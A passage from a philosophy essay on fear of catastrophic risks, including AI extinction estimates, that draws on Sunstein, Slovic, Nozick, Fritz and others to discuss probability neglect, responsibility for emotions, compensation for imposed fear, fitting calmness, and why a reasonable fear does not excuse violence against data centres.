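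Two people who both put the chance of extinction at 0.1% could disagree in the same way. Someone who accepts a 10% chance and says there is nothing to fear has a much weaker defence, because it is hard to imagine a sensible threshold for fear that such a danger would not cross.

### Do people ignore the odds?

People may not adjust their fear to the probability at all. In *Probability Neglect*, Sunstein (2002) argues that when a possible outcome arouses strong emotions, people focus on how bad it would be and pay too little attention to how likely it is. Some of his evidence comes from Rottenstreich and Hsee's experiment with electric shocks.

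Sunstein also ran his own experiment. He asked about a hundred law students at the University of Chicago how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk caused by arsenic in drinking water. Some students considered a risk of 1 in 100,000 and others a risk of 1 in a million. Half of the questions simply mentioned cancer, while the other half described it as gruesome and intensely painful. The students gave these answers:

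| Risk removed | Plain description: median (mean) | Vivid description: median (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 ($194) | $100 ($241) |
| 1 in a million | $25 ($71) | $100 ($133) |

On the standard theory, removing a risk ten times as large should be worth about ten times as much or more. The median payment was only four times as high for the larger risk when students read the plain description, and it was the same for both risks when they read the vivid one. On average, though, even students who read the vivid description paid 1.8 times as much to remove the larger risk.

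The experiment was small, with about 25 students in each group, who chose from seven amounts between $0 and "$800 or more". But other studies support its finding. Howard Kunreuther and his colleagues found that people would pay about the same for insurance whether the risk was 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million. Emotion cannot fully explain this, since people also neglect probabilities in calmer settings. As Sunstein notes, most people have little idea what a risk of 1 in 100,000 means until they can compare it with another risk.

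People who understand the numbers can still be afraid. Sunstein flew about a week after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and had a miserable night beforehand, even though he believed the danger was very low.

He is mainly concerned with excessive fear, which can lead governments to spend heavily on tiny risks and travellers to drive when flying would be safer. But his evidence does not show whether people fear too much or too little. If someone would pay almost as much to avoid a 1% chance of a shock as a 99% chance, she may be too worried about the first or not worried enough about the second. Similarly, if one reader hears that the chance of extinction is 0.1%, another hears that it is 10%, and both are equally afraid, at least one of them has the wrong level of fear, possibly the reader who heard 10% and is not afraid enough.

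### Dread, consent and control

Another explanation is that people care about more than probability and the number of deaths. The psychologist Paul Slovic asked people to rate hazards and found that perceived risk rose with dread and, to a lesser extent, with unfamiliarity. In surveys he summarised in 1987, students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th. In related surveys, people guessed that nuclear power's death toll in a normal year was among the lowest on the list but thought an accident could be catastrophic, which suggests that the public had not simply overestimated how many people it killed.

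AI resembles nuclear power in these respects. In *AI could possibly end humanity but how are humans supposed to process*, Broad and Metz asked James Hammitt, director of the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, about the alarm of September 2026. He said that "we tolerate risks that we're used to but fear the new ones," and that people don't understand AI or feel in control of it.

Slovic found that the hazards people dread most also tend to be those they consider involuntary, uncontrollable and unfair. Their fear, which critics of the public often treat as an error, may therefore be partly a reaction to how others have treated them. Wolff thought this was true of people who blamed a railway for a crash. Sunstein himself accepts that ordinary people sometimes care, rationally, about values that experts disregard. He insists only that it is a mistake to consider how bad an outcome is and forget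 how likely it is.

This defence works better for lack of control than for lack of consent. A driver who sees ice ahead can brake, but her passenger can't, so a danger that people can't control may be more likely to harm them. Lack of consent doesn't make an outcome more likely or more painful. If two neighbours face the same 1 in 1,000 chance of harm and only one agreed to it, the other has a better reason to be angry, but not a better reason to be afraid. When he says he is frightened, he may be expressing anger as well as fear, and a company that replies by explaining the probability addresses only the fear.

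Feelings of control can also mislead people. A driver may feel safer than an airline passenger, although she can do little about a lorry coming towards her.

### Can people answer for feelings they did not choose?

Even an exaggerated fear is not necessarily anyone's fault. Greenberg (2005), in *Is one responsible for one's feelings and emotions*, describes a conflict in how people ordinarily think. Emotions seem to happen to us without our control, yet we expect people to have certain emotions and criticise them for having others. If responsibility requires control, this criticism looks unfair. We could drop that requirement, but a philosopher on AskPhilosophers, a public question-and-answer website, thinks this would be a bad idea because the requirement captures the difference between voluntary and involuntary actions so well.

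Robert Adams (1985), in *Involuntary Sins*, argues that a person who is angry without good cause can be blamed for the anger itself, whether or not he chose it. He holds that an attitude can be objectionable even when it doesn't lead to bad behaviour, and gives the example of someone who is self-righteous but behaves impeccably. Sherman (1999), in *Taking Responsibility for our Emotions*, similarly observes that we find fault with hatred or ingratitude when we notice it behind someone's kind actions.

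Angela Smith defended a related view in 2005, beginning with the example of a woman who forgets a close friend's birthday. The woman did not decide to forget, but her friend may be hurt, because what people remember often reflects what they care about. Smith concluded that people can answer for attitudes that depend on their own judgements, even if they never chose them. People answer for an attitude, in this sense, when others can fairly ask them to justify it, and a frightened person may have an excellent justification for being afraid.

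People who think blame requires control need not excuse every feeling. Nobody can stop being afraid by deciding to, but most people can decide what to read before bed, whether to check an alarming claim and whether to see a doctor. A drunk driver may be unable to steer, but we still blame him because he could have stopped drinking. Similarly, someone might be to blame for a fear he carelessly encouraged.

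### Panic, prejudice and second-hand fear

Suppose a man reads about Hubinger's estimate in a supermarket and has a panic attack. On the control view, he is blameless because he cannot control the attack, unless he brought it on by ignoring his doctor or reading about little else for weeks. Smith's view would probably excuse him too, because if he thinks the shop is safe and his heart races anyway, the attack doesn't reflect his judgement. Asking him to justify it would make as little sense as asking him to justify a cramp.

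The two views differ on prejudice. A woman grew up hearing that men from a certain country are violent, and she tenses whenever one sits next to her on the bus, though she never moves away or says anything. If blame requires control, she has done nothing wrong until she notices the habit and fails to work on it. Adams thought that a graduate of the Hitler Youth deserved reproach for his hateful beliefs however he had acquired them, and Adams would presumably say something similar about her fear. The man beside her would have good reason to agree, because she is treating him as a threat when he has done nothing. Her upbringing seems to make her less blameworthy, but her attitude still seems to wrong him.

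Her fear also does not fit, but because the man is harmless, not because the fear insults him. An emotion can be accurate and still be objectionable. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Rational Sentimentalism* gives the example of a racist joke, which may be funny even though there are moral reasons not to laugh.

Most fear of AI catastrophe is different again, because people have learned it from experts who disagree. Unlike Hubinger, Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told Broad and Metz that such dangers were very far away and that he would worry much more about a virus escaping from a laboratory. A nurse with no technical training can't settle this argument, so she can either suspend judgement or divide her confidence between the experts.

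In either case, she still has something to fear. Suppose she thinks Hubinger's figure has only a 1% chance of being right, and that otherwise there is no danger. Her estimate is then 1% of 10%, or 0.1%, the same as in Terrible Lottery. To be entitled to complete calm, she would have to be very sure he was wrong, and it is hard to see how she could be.

Laypeople may therefore rely on published estimates as evidence that the danger deserves attention, but they have less reason to trust the exact figures. A surgeon can base a 10% chance of complications on earlier patients, while AI researchers have no earlier extinctions to base their estimates on. Several estimates may also share one source. Zack Korman, who founded an AI security company, told Broad and Metz that many people who fear extinction interpret events through a story that their community has told for more than a decade. If ten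 researchers learned the story from one another, their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had reached it separately, though that doesn't make the story false.

Fear the nurse acquires this way is not her fault on either view. She did not choose it, and if asked to justify it, she can say that people who build these systems told her they were dangerous. The case is different if she follows only the most frightening accounts and refuses to read any reply to them. She can control what she reads, and the refusal may show that she cares more about the excitement than about the truth.

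### Who pays for fear that people could have avoided?

A company that imposes a risk might accept all this and still object to paying for any fear that people could easily have reduced. It could appeal to Nozick's rule that compensation covers only what a reasonably prudent victim would have lost. Nozick tentatively assumes that such a victim takes precautions and adjusts her plans.

Suppose a neighbour of the leaking plant never opens the company's second letter, which offers an appointment with a doctor, and so is afraid for 200 days. Each day of fear counts as a $10 loss. Going to the appointment would have cost her $100 in time and fares but cut her fear to 50 days. She loses $2,000, while a prudent neighbour would have lost $600. Under Nozick's rule the company owes her $600, and she bears the other $1,400. If the company had to cover her whole loss, she would have no financial reason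 to go, although Nozick points out that it might then save money by paying her to.

The rule divides a loss between her and the company, and she may have to bear part of it without deserving blame. But fear differs from most losses the rule might apply to. A person with a broken window knows how to board it up, whereas a person with an anxiety disorder can follow every piece of good advice and remain terrified. It seems fairest to ask which steps she could reasonably have taken, and to hold the company liable for the fear that would have remained even if she had taken them. Judging her by how calm a prudent person would have been might penalize her for her illness. Courts that ask whether a fear was reasonable have to make a similar choice.

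Combined with Fritz's account of prudence, Nozick's rule can produce an odd result. Suppose the exposure is over, the danger is real, and nothing can detect or treat the illness. Fear is fitting but useless, so a perfectly prudent person would put the matter out of her mind within an afternoon. The company would then owe its neighbours compensation for only one afternoon of fear, even if they worried for years, because it had left them with nothing useful to do. Expecting only ordinary prudence from people avoids this result, since ordinary prudence includes keeping a doctor's appointment but not forgetting at will that one may be dying.

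### Handing out tranquillisers

In a note, Nozick asks whether someone who imposes a risk may give tranquillisers to everyone exposed, so that they will not feel very afraid, instead of compensating them. He also asks whether the people exposed should have to tranquillise themselves, so that their fear is no concern of the person imposing the risk if they neglect to. He leaves both questions open.

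Preventing the neighbours' fear with a drug could cost less than compensating them for it. If 1,000 neighbours would each be afraid for 50 days, compensation at $10 a day would cost $500,000, while a safe drug that prevented the fear for $1 a day would cost $50,000. The company could hardly force anyone to take the drug, since putting it into someone's body without her consent is as clear a boundary crossing as poisoning her with a leak. But it could offer the drug, and some neighbours might be grateful.

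A person has better reasons to refuse the pills than to refuse to open a letter. The letter might correct a mistake, and a fear that rests on a mistake is worth losing. The pills remove an accurate fear as readily as an exaggerated one, and they may also remove the worry that would have led her to get a scan. They don't change her risk of illness. If the neighbours had to buy their own pills, they would be paying to relieve their fear of a danger the company created.

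A modern developer could offer something similar by making its chatbot a free counsellor for people who are afraid of AI. This might help someone who has taken a film as a prediction of what AI will do. But users would need to know whether the chatbot was correcting their beliefs or merely soothing them, and they would have to take the word of a company that benefits if they calm down.

### When is calmness a fault?

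If people can be too frightened, they can presumably also be too calm. Fritz imagines learning for the first time that there is a significant chance of massive ecological disaster, and feeling only the twinge he has when his niece is about to stub her toe. That twinge is far too weak to be fitting. He argues that someone who feels nothing is open to the same criticism, since no anxiety is even further from the right amount than a little. He concludes that the standard of fittingness requires fitting anxiety rather than merely allowing it.

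There are so many bad possibilities that almost everyone fails to meet this demand nearly all the time. Fritz accepts this, and thinks meeting the demand would be deeply imprudent. He doubts that limiting it to serious dangers would help much. Suppose you are trapped behind a transparent barrier, watching a child play with a toy that has a 5% chance of blinding her in one eye. Fritz thinks staying perfectly calm would be unfitting even here, and a single news bulletin contains many things that are both worse and more likely.

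In 2019 the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg told the World Economic Forum in Davos, "I want you to panic." *Toward a strong normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle* asks what kind of "ought" such a demand involves. It could mean that climate change merits panic, or that panic would get people to act. The second claim could be false even if the first were true, because panicking people often act badly. Paytas (2021) goes further in *Be not afraid*, arguing that a fearless person is better off than a brave but frightened one because she has no inner conflict and acts on her values more reliably.

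In another of Fritz's cases, someone injects you with a drug that removes all your anxiety while you wait for news of the operation. You have not become a worse person, because you care about the patient as much as before. Calmness is therefore a moral failing when it comes from not caring, or when a person protects it by refusing to look at anything that might disturb it.

Suppose two executives both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%. If one sleeps well but delays a new system until outside testers have examined it, while the other lies awake every night but releases his on schedule, the public has more reason to complain about the second, despite his suffering. A third executive, who stays calm by never opening the safety reports, is worse than either. A nurse who thinks about the danger for an evening and then goes back to her patients hasn't failed anyone.

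### Why a reasonable fear does not excuse violence

Suppose a man who accepts Hubinger's estimate burns down a data centre and badly injures a guard. His lawyer might say that anyone who believed what he believed would have been terrified. According to the legal philosopher John Gardner, people who offer an emotional excuse claim that their emotion was reasonable and that they acted because of it. The man could perhaps show both. But while a reasonable fear gives him a reason to want the danger reduced, it does not make every way of trying to reduce it reasonable.

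Few people would blame a woman in Hawaii who broke a stranger's door to take shelter during the false missile alert, if she thought she had minutes to live and saw nowhere else to go. She would have damaged only a door, and she should pay for the repair. The arsonist, by contrast, had weeks to think, could have campaigned or protested, and had little reason to expect that one fire would stop an industry with many other data centres.

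The arsonist might use the calculation that seemed to favour warning people, and argue that even a tiny cut in the chance of extinction would save thousands of expected lives. But he has no evidence that his fire would achieve one, and fear makes it harder to judge whether it would. Someone convinced that delaying AI will deny millions of patients their cures could use the same calculation to justify attacking people who want to slow AI down. Unlike a warning, a fire also gives the people it affects no chance to disagree. The guard could complain, as the neighbours did about the plant, that somebody put him in danger without asking.
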